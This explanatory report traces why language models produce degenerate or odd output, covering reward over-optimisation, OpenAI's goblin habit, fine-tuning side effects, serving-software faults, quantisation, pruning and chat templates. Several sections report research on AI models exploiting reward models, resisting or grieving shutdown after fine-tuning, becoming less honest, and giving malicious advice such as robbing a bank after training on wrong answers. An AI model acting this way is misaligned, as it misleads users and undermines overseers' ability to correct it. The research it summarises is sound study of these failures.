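A program can check the answer to a maths problem but can't directly check whether a reply is helpful, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Its scores are fairly reliable for replies like those in its training set. As training changes the language model, more of its replies are out-of-distribution inputs for the reward model. Training also favours replies that score highly, whether the score reflects good writing or the reward model's mistakes, much as a search for adversarial examples finds an image classifier's errors.

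Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the result. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement, and trained language models against imperfect copies of it. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the imperfect score suggested that everything was going well. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows

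gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of D, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when D is about 20. By the time D reaches 148, the gain is back to zero, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start.

A stronger penalty is only a partial remedy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it could keep a model from moving too far from the original model. But at a given distance, it raised the imperfect score without measurably raising the gold score.

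Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Such training can exaggerate features such as length, especially in small models, presumably because longer answers are often better. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

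DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of replies. The developers had balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. But as the language model trained against it, the reward rose while the language model's results on programming contest problems fell. The developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For that stage they also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. The evidence for over-optimisation is a single chart, and it shows worse programming rather than worse prose.

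### Reasoning in two languages

A reward can also be accurate but incomplete. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, learned from rewards alone, without first training on example conversations. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one reply.

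DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mostly English and Chinese. That explains why the model could mix them, but most bilingual people don't switch languages halfway through a calculation that someone else has to read. The reward gave the model no reason to avoid it, because a correct answer earned the same whatever language the reasoning was in. (A stray foreign character in a reply can also come from a software fault, with no change to the model at all.)

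The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the current one. Over 10,400 steps, the model could therefore drift a long way from the original while staying close to its latest reference. Words such as "wait", "but" and "mistake" also became five to seven times as frequent during training, though they may well have helped the model find errors.

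For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target language was English, reasoning with 90 English words out of 100 would earn a reward of 0.9. Researchers tested this reward by training a 7-billion-weight model with and without it. Without it, the model gradually mixed languages more during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, the maths results were about the same, and the programming results were slightly worse. The model's original training text was the same in both cases, so the reward made the difference.

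It is unclear why rewarding language consistency reduced accuracy. Perhaps some steps are easier to express in one language than in the other, or perhaps any additional reward weakens the incentive to get the answer right. DeepSeek accepted the lower accuracy because people prefer reasoning they can read.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find the increase alarming at the time.

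The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports. OpenAI investigated again and traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others, although a third of them came from other responses.

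The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains some of this. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the personality. When OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't, the reward scored the ones with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but with a weak penalty, a small difference could be enough to create the habit.

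The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. This may be because the same weights handle both cases. If training adds 1 to the logit of "goblin" in every context, the word's probability is multiplied by about 2.7 as long as it stays rare, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

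OpenAI infers from these measurements that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. This is plausible, but the company reports no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward, which would be the decisive test. A different reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also produce equal proportional rises. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo writes that some users had noticed it for at least a year. The reward may therefore have amplified an existing tendency rather than created one.

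OpenAI also infers a feedback loop, because it fine-tunes models on some of its models' outputs. If these include rewarded outputs that mention goblins, the next model learns the habit from them too, much as faults multiplied in the translation experiments. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but OpenAI doesn't report how many such examples there were or estimate how much they contributed.

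OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made these changes together, a decline in creature words in later models wouldn't show which of them had worked. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

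The whole explanation comes from OpenAI, the only one with the training records, and the press coverage repeats it without independent tests. Most of the affected replies were not degenerate, because they were sound answers that happened to mention goblins. There may have been exceptions. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's lead researcher Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin.

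### Side effects of harmless-looking examples

Even without a reward, supervised fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects far from those in its training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated bird names, and the models began to answer as if it were the 19th century (recounted in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

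The old names may be good evidence of when the writer lived. Suppose that 1% of the writers in a model's pretraining text lived in the 19th century, and that they used each old name ten times as often as other writers did. After one old name, the probability that the writer is from that century is 9%, and after three it is 91%. Fine-tuning doesn't do this calculation, but if it strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable, the model may learn to write like someone from the 19th century more easily than it learns a long list of old bird names.

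Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets with such side effects. They chose eight behaviours, including the 19th-century persona, resistance to being shut down and distress when users are hostile. Their software produced datasets of about 150 questions and answers and fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on each. It looked for datasets that caused the behaviour but seemed ordinary to other language models. One method repeatedly edited a description of a dataset and kept the most successful versions, while others rewrote or filtered existing examples. Lists of forbidden words, such as "Victorian", kept the behaviour itself out of the examples.

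To measure a behaviour, the researchers asked the fine-tuned model 75 to 96 questions, such as where most people buy their food nowadays, and had another model grade the answers. The control was the same model before fine-tuning, which never showed the 19th-century persona under the stricter of two graders. A dataset counted if the fine-tuned model scored above the control's 95% confidence interval and at least three answers showed the behaviour. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 met both conditions.

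The best evidence comes from five other models that weren't used in the search. The researchers fine-tuned each one on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. For the 19th-century persona, 85% did. These results are hard to explain as luck with one small model.

People found the effects hard to foresee. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples of the data, and 63% of their guesses named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it answered criticism with repetitive apologies, which is close to a repetition loop. Someone checking the examples would have seen no sign of this behaviour.

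The researchers deliberately searched for these datasets, so their number doesn't show how often an ordinary dataset has such effects. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. The control also can't rule out that almost any fine-tuning would have the same effect. This is a particular concern for resistance to shutdown, where Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning merely made the model answer questions it used to answer with a disclaimer. But such side effects do occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that a dataset about business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

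Side effects also vary from model to model. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory, neither of which was in the training text. The paper reports that the effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two models with published weights.

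How far a habit spreads may be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the habit appeared in other subjects. If p is its rate in the trained subject and q its rate in another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the Gaussian curve, as in the calculation of the nearest image error. Each pair of subjects had its own line, and different models mostly fell on the same one. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the habit in the trained subject too. Changing only the last few layers gave a flatter line for unsafe answers. Flattery was about as frequent in new subjects as in the trained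 one, whichever layers changed, which resembles the even spread of the goblins. These examples were faulty by design, however, and the researchers discarded any test in which at least a quarter of the replies were degenerate. The lines therefore don't predict word salad or loops.

### Is this still a data problem?

Old bird names and recycled goblins are training data, so one could still blame the data. A practical test of that is whether someone could have found the fault by checking the examples.

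Experiments at OpenAI separate two of the possibilities. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, with three training runs for each version. The models trained on wrong answers also gave malicious or unethical advice on unrelated questions. One model trained only on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The models trained on correct answers did not give such advice, so the cause was the errors in the training examples, which a mechanic could have found in the car data.

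The researchers then had a reasoning model, o3-mini, write its own training answers instead of supplying them, and a grading program rewarded either the accurate or the inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers again produced malicious replies to unrelated questions. Because the fault was in the grading, there were no faulty examples to remove before training. The models also became more incoherent as this training went on, so the researchers analysed earlier versions in which less than 5% of replies were incoherent.

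| Case | What was at fault | Would checking the examples have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad car advice | The examples | Yes |
| Reward for inaccurate answers | The incentive | No, there were no example answers |
| Mixed languages in R1-Zero | The incentive, which ignored language | No, for the same reason |
| Goblins | The incentive, later perhaps the examples too | Only after the habit had reached them |
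| Old bird names | The generalisation | Probably not |

The categories can overlap. The bad car advice was a fault in the examples, but none of it recommended bank robbery, so the model also had to generalise in an unexpected way. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the cause and found a pattern they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. The bad advice therefore seems to have strengthened a pattern the model had already learned in pretraining.

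Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious elsewhere, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the malice completely. But if extra examples cure a strange habit, that alone doesn't show that bad examples caused it, since extra examples might also cure a habit that came from a reward.

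## When is the serving software at fault and not the model?

Even a well-trained model can produce nonsense if the software that runs it is faulty. Identical weights can also produce different text on two machines when nothing is broken, because the machines may round numbers differently. Rounding rarely causes gibberish by itself, but it contributed to one of the faults described below.

### Sums that depend on their order

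Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. If a format keeps three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has only 128 steps between each power of two and the next. Numbers between 1 and 2 are therefore about 0.0078 apart, and numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

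*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

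A chip calculates a logit by adding up thousands of products. It splits the work into partial sums, and the split depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they process together. The same logit can therefore differ slightly between machines. The table shows how three formats store two close logits.

| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32 | 20.03 becomes | 20.05 becomes |
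|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 0.125 | 20 | 20 |
| fp16 (16 bits) | 0.0156 | 20.031 | 20.047 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 0.000002 | 20.03 | 20.05 |

In bf16 the two logits round to the same value, so greedy decoding breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token with the lower ID. If a different order of addition raises one of the logits to 20.125, the next value bf16 can represent, that token wins.

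This seems to have happened in a case that Yuan and colleagues published. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was just ahead, with 46.65% against 46.64%, and the answer continued differently. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, or exp(0.125), so the logits were probably one bf16 step apart on the first set-up and tied on the second.

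Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same chips in both bf16 and fp16. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy replies differed, depending on the model and the task. In one test with 100 school maths problems, 59 replies differed, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied in bf16. For one model with 3 billion weights, changing the format switched 19% of its maths answers between right and wrong.

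Long replies offer more chances for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME problems with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bf16, 6 in fp16 and 0 in fp32. In bf16, the length of its replies to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Some of the longest replies may have been loops, since Pipis and colleagues found that this model looped in about half of its greedy replies to AIME problems. If so, a rounding error can decide whether a reply gets stuck, but the tendency to loop comes from the weights.

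### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

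Thinking Machines argue that parallel processing isn't the main cause of such differences in text generation, though people often blame it. The common explanation is that many processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of addition unpredictable too. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), the result was the same to the last bit every time.

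The same prompt can get different replies because of batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the service is. The numerical routines add numbers in whatever order is fast for that batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, though not on what they write. When Thinking Machines replaced these routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies to the same prompt were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a separate test load that normally took 26.

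Du and colleagues tried a faster fix for differences between number formats. Their program recalculates the logits in 32-bit arithmetic only when the top two are less than 0.001 apart, which adds under 4% to the running time. On different chips, this raised the share of identical replies by 12 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the server processed eight or more requests together, which is presumably normal for a busy commercial service.

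Batching may also explain why GPT-3 gave varying replies to glitch tokens at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding was the cause. But batching is a poor explanation for gibberish, because a healthy model's top two candidates for the next token are usually both sensible. Swapping them usually still gives fluent text, as it did with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace.

### Three faults at Anthropic

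In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made its Claude models give worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each fault in unusual detail.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic doesn't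 explain why servers set up for long texts gave worse answers to short ones.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English found the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

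The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later found that the cause was mixed precision. The model calculated its probabilities in bf16, but the chip's processor works in 32-bit arithmetic, and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) was allowed to run some steps in 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree.

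For example, suppose a simple filter first finds that the highest logit is 20.05 in 32-bit arithmetic, then keeps only tokens whose bf16 logit is at least that high. The top token's logit rounds to 20 in bf16, so the filter removes the one token it should always keep.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, but it had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used an approximate version of top-k selection to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method may misjudge a few of the least probable candidates, which should be harmless. But because of a compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could drop the most probable token.

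Dropping the most likely token does the most damage when the model is most certain of it. In the toy model from the beginning of the report, dropping "mat" would leave "chair" with 88% and "cheese" with 12%, so the text might still make sense. After "the United States of", however, the right token may have 99.9% of the probability. If the software drops it, the software rescales the remaining 0.1% to 100% and has to pick a token to which the model gave almost no probability.

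The fault was also hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the selection step, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change for all three, although it never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4. It then switched to exact top-k selection, which was a little slower, and moved more calculations to 32-bit arithmetic.

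Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and its own evaluations had missed the faults. Its evidence that the weights did not cause them is still convincing. The second and third faults did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms, and Anthropic fixed all three without retraining any models.

### Wrong numbers, blank replies and lost reasoning

ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024 for a similar reason, according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). On 20 February, an optimisation introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The numerical routines gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so the model chose "slightly wrong numbers". Neighbouring token numbers can stand for unrelated words, which may be why a slight error produced nonsense. The report doesn't show whether the bug changed the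 token numbers directly or the logits used to choose them.

The timeline also suggests that the software was at fault. At 11:40 p.m. OpenAI announced that it was investigating, and seven minutes later it announced that it had identified the problem. ChatGPT was working normally by 7:14 the next morning, and OpenAI could hardly have cleaned a corpus and retrained the model in that time. Grok's word salad looks similar but may have a different cause.

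Serving faults can also produce empty replies. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) reports that a bug gave users empty completions during a larger breakdown on 17 June 2024. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that many users got blank responses in February 2025 after a misconfigured internal experiment flooded the servers with traffic. The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found had a different cause, since they were the model's most probable output, but a user can't tell the two kinds of blank apart by looking at them.

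Software further from the model can also cause problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints from that spring to three changes in the company's products. The servers running the models worked properly, and programs that called the models directly were unaffected.

One of the changes produced something close to degenerate output. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn of that session. Claude still had a record of what it had done but not why, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

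The other two changes made answers worse but not bizarre. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. In April, it added instructions to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Engineers later tested removing individual instructions and found that the length limits caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic withdrew them. Both changes worked as intended, without bugs, but their designers had underestimated how much they would reduce answer quality.

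### Rounding the weights themselves

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed version usually keeps the original's name, although its weights differ from those the developer trained. Unlike a routing error, a fault caused by compression remains until someone replaces the compressed file.

Quantisation stores weights, and sometimes also activations (the values that the network calculates as it reads a text), with fewer bits. A simple method spreads a limited number of levels evenly between the lowest and highest value in a group and rounds every value to the nearest level. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, give the distance between levels as

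step = (highest − lowest) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits. With 8 bits, the denominator is 127. If all activations lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.016, which preserves most of the differences between them. But if a single activation is 1,000, the step grows to 7.9. All the ordinary values then round to the same level, and the differences between them are gone.

Language models do contain such extreme activations, and Yu and colleagues traced them to a handful of weights. In Llama-7B, one weight in an early layer, which they call a "super weight", multiplies an already large value into an enormous one. Connections that bypass the layers carry this value unchanged through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues set the weight to zero and measured the effect on seven standard tests and on Wikipedia text.

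| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| The super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing one weight out of about 7 billion did far more damage than removing 7,000 others, some of them larger. The last row shows that the extreme activation accounts for only part of the effect. Without the super weight, probability moved from meaningful words to very common ones. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

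When the distribution is this flat, replies can be complete gibberish. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, had Llama-7B complete a sentence about its favourite condiment. The intact model produced "mustard. I love the taste." With the super weight set to zero, it produced a short string of punctuation, Greek letters and a Chinese character. Wesel suggests that changing a single 1 to a 0 in memory might have the same effect. This is plausible because in bf16, one such change in the bits that set a weight's scale can divide an ordinary weight by 2⁶⁴, making it almost zero.

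*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeats the removal on ten models. Five collapsed when the researchers removed the weights listed by Yu and colleagues. The other five were unaffected, and the researchers conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. This conclusion is weak, because in those five they removed the largest weights. Yu and colleagues search instead for the weights that cause extreme activations, which they say need not be the largest, so the five models may have super weights that nobody removed.

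Their results for OLMo-7B also show that multiple-choice tests can understate damage to a model. Removing two weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, so it could hardly predict text at all, but its accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. To answer correctly, the model only had to rate the right option as less improbable than the other three.

Quantising a model can damage its super weight, but it doesn't have to make the model produce gibberish. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding became competitive with more elaborate methods if the software kept the extreme activations at high precision. When rounding weights, preserving the super weight exactly and limiting the other outliers helped. The risk is greatest when someone compresses a model with a crude method and checks only that it loads and answers a few questions.

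### Pruned models and loops

Pruning, another way to shrink a model, removes weights or entire layers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, pruned a Llama model, fine-tuned it to recover lost knowledge, and had it continue passages from Wikipedia for 200 tokens. They counted a text as degenerate if a repeated phrase made up a large part of it.

| Model | Top-p sampling (p = 0.9) | Greedy decoding |
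|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts of each layer removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

After pruning and fine-tuning, the share of degenerate texts roughly doubled or rose even more. The fine-tuning may account for some of the increase, because this comparison has no unpruned model with the same fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. If R is the chance of entering a loop, and ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more token, then the chance of a loop that lasts at least ℓ more tokens is at most

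R × ρ^ℓ

A small change in ρ has a large effect on long loops, as in the earlier example of a repeated ten-token sentence. With top-p sampling, ρ depends on how much of the probability left after the cut is on tokens that continue the loop rather than leave it.

The original model sometimes has several good candidates for the next token, with similar probabilities. Lee and colleagues argue that pruning can make one candidate much more likely than the others, which makes a loop harder to leave. They also found that the start of a loop matters in the original model. When they replaced only the first two tokens of each loop with other likely candidates and regenerated the rest, the share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling.

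An operator can't do this during generation, because nobody knows that a loop has started until it repeats. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a pruned model on pairs of continuations, one that looped and one that didn't, starting where the loop began. They also focused the training on tokens the original model was confident about. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods together reduced the share of degenerate texts from 7.3% to 0.6%. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1, so a developer choosing by perplexity alone would have picked the version that looped more.

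### The wrong chat template

Sometimes the weights and the arithmetic are both fine, but the software formats the conversation incorrectly. A language model reads a conversation as one long string of tokens. During post-training, developers use special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends, and the model learns to answer in that layout. The rules for this layout are called the chat template. Each model family tends to have its own template, so anyone who runs an open model has to use the matching one.

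A mistake in the template makes every request an out-of-distribution input, even when the question is ordinary. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. If the tokenizer splits a marker into ordinary characters, the model doesn't receive the single token used in training. If the software waits for the wrong end-of-reply token, it doesn't stop when the model produces the right one. The model then continues past the finished answer until it reaches the length limit, and may generate the user's next message and a reply to it.

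Leaving out the template doesn't always cause a visible breakdown. Du and colleagues ran their main accuracy tests without one, and the models still solved some of the problems. They treat these scores as a minimum for what each model could achieve with its proper template. An operator may therefore see performance only somewhat worse than advertised and blame the model's training.

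## How can one tell which cause produced a given output?

Most faults are hard to recognise from the output alone. A wrong chat template and a badly trained model can produce equally poor answers, and a repetition loop can come from greedy decoding, a pruned model or software that waits for the wrong end-of-reply token. Symptoms can also vary between users of the same company's models. Anthropic said its three faults in 2025 produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

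How much a piece of evidence helps depends on how much more likely it is under one cause than under another:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

If two causes produce loops about equally often, seeing a loop doesn't change the odds between them. But if half of a user's requests end in a loop, and the server and the weights seem equally likely to be at fault, the user can run the same weights on another machine ten times. If none of those runs loops, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the weights, because faulty weights would produce ten clean runs with a probability of only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For a fault that affects one reply in 100, ten clean runs are very little evidence, because they would happen about 90% of the time even if the weights were at fault.

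### Changing one thing at a time

The table lists one test for each cause. A reference implementation is a simple, slow program that runs the model's weights without the shortcuts that commercial servers use.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Supports the cause | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving stack | Run the model on a reference implementation | Weights, full prompt, decoding settings | The fault disappears | It is equally common |
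| Decoding | Temperature, top-p or repetition penalty | Weights, prompt, software | The fault's frequency changes sharply | It hardly changes |
| Glitch token | Spell the suspect string with other tokens | Rest of the prompt, weights, settings | The fault disappears | Every spelling fails |
| Adversarial sensitivity | Paraphrase the request, or change its spacing | Meaning, weights, settings | Only a few versions fail | Nearly all versions fail |
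| Out-of-distribution input | Replace the input with a more familiar one | Task, weights, settings | Familiar inputs work | They fail as often |
| Post-training | Use the checkpoint (saved weights) from before this stage | Text to continue, decoding, software | The fault is absent or much rarer | It is equally common |
| Training data | Search the training text for suspect examples, then retrain without them | Architecture, training settings, amount of text | The fault disappears from several retrained copies | It remains |
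| Objective or architecture | Train with another objective or layer design | Training data, amount of training | The fault disappears | It remains |

It makes sense to start with the reference implementation, because a bug in the token-selection code can look like a decoding problem. If a different temperature bypasses the faulty code, the fault disappears and the operator blames the old temperature. The memorised German sentences showed that paraphrasing can't rule out the training data as the cause.

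Retraining needs the most care. A fair comparison also requires removing an equal amount of other text from a second copy and repeating both runs with several seeds. Even then, a problem with the training itself can look like an effect of the data. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on a mixture with many silent clips, and training ended with a very high error of 9.76 because the training steps were too large. Too much silence had seemed to be the cause, since other mixtures containing the same clips ended between 1.1 and 1.2. But the same mixture reached 0.64 when Zolkepli made the steps five times smaller.

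Someone with only a chat window can repeat a request, reword it, respell a suspect name and try again another day. Some companies also let customers set the temperature. Some models are available from several companies, so a customer can send the same request to two services and compare the outputs. This is only a rough substitute for testing against a reference implementation, because the two services may use different instructions or versions of the model. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read the probability of every token. Comparing the model before and after post-training also requires the earlier checkpoint, which developers don't always publish.

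For most commercial models, only the developer can search the training text, retrain the model, find out which server produced a reply or inspect the rewards. OpenAI, for example, compared the reward scores of outputs with and without creature words.

### A Thai word in an English answer

Suppose a user asks a tax question in English and the answer has a Thai word in the middle. The user should first check whether anything in the conversation explains it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes code-switching, in which a speaker deliberately mixes languages, from a model's erroneous switch. A Thai term might be appropriate in an answer about Thai tax law, but this question gave the model no reason to use one.

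The output has four plausible causes: the training text mixes languages, reward training ignored the language of the answer, sampling drew an improbable token, or a serving fault corrupted the probabilities, as happened at Anthropic. For any two of these causes, one of three tests can tell them apart.

| Test | What it separates | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request many times to the service and to a reference implementation | A serving fault from each of the other three causes | Thai words appear more often on the service if serving is at fault, and about equally often otherwise |
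| Give the reference implementation the exact text before the Thai word and read the next-token probabilities | An unlucky draw from mixed-language data, and from reward training | The Thai token has a tiny probability if the draw was unlucky, and a substantial one if the model learned to switch |
| Read the same probabilities in the checkpoints from before and after reward training | Mixed-language data from reward training | The Thai token is already probable before reward training if the data are at fault, and becomes probable only afterwards if the reward is |

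Lowering the temperature also makes unlucky draws much rarer. Suppose that at each of 500 positions the right token has a probability of 90% and the only possible Thai token has a probability of 0.01%. At temperature 1, about one reply in 20 contains Thai. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so the Thai token's probability falls to about 0.0000012%, and only about one reply in 160,000 contains Thai. If Thai words remain common at the lower temperature, unlucky draws are a poor explanation.

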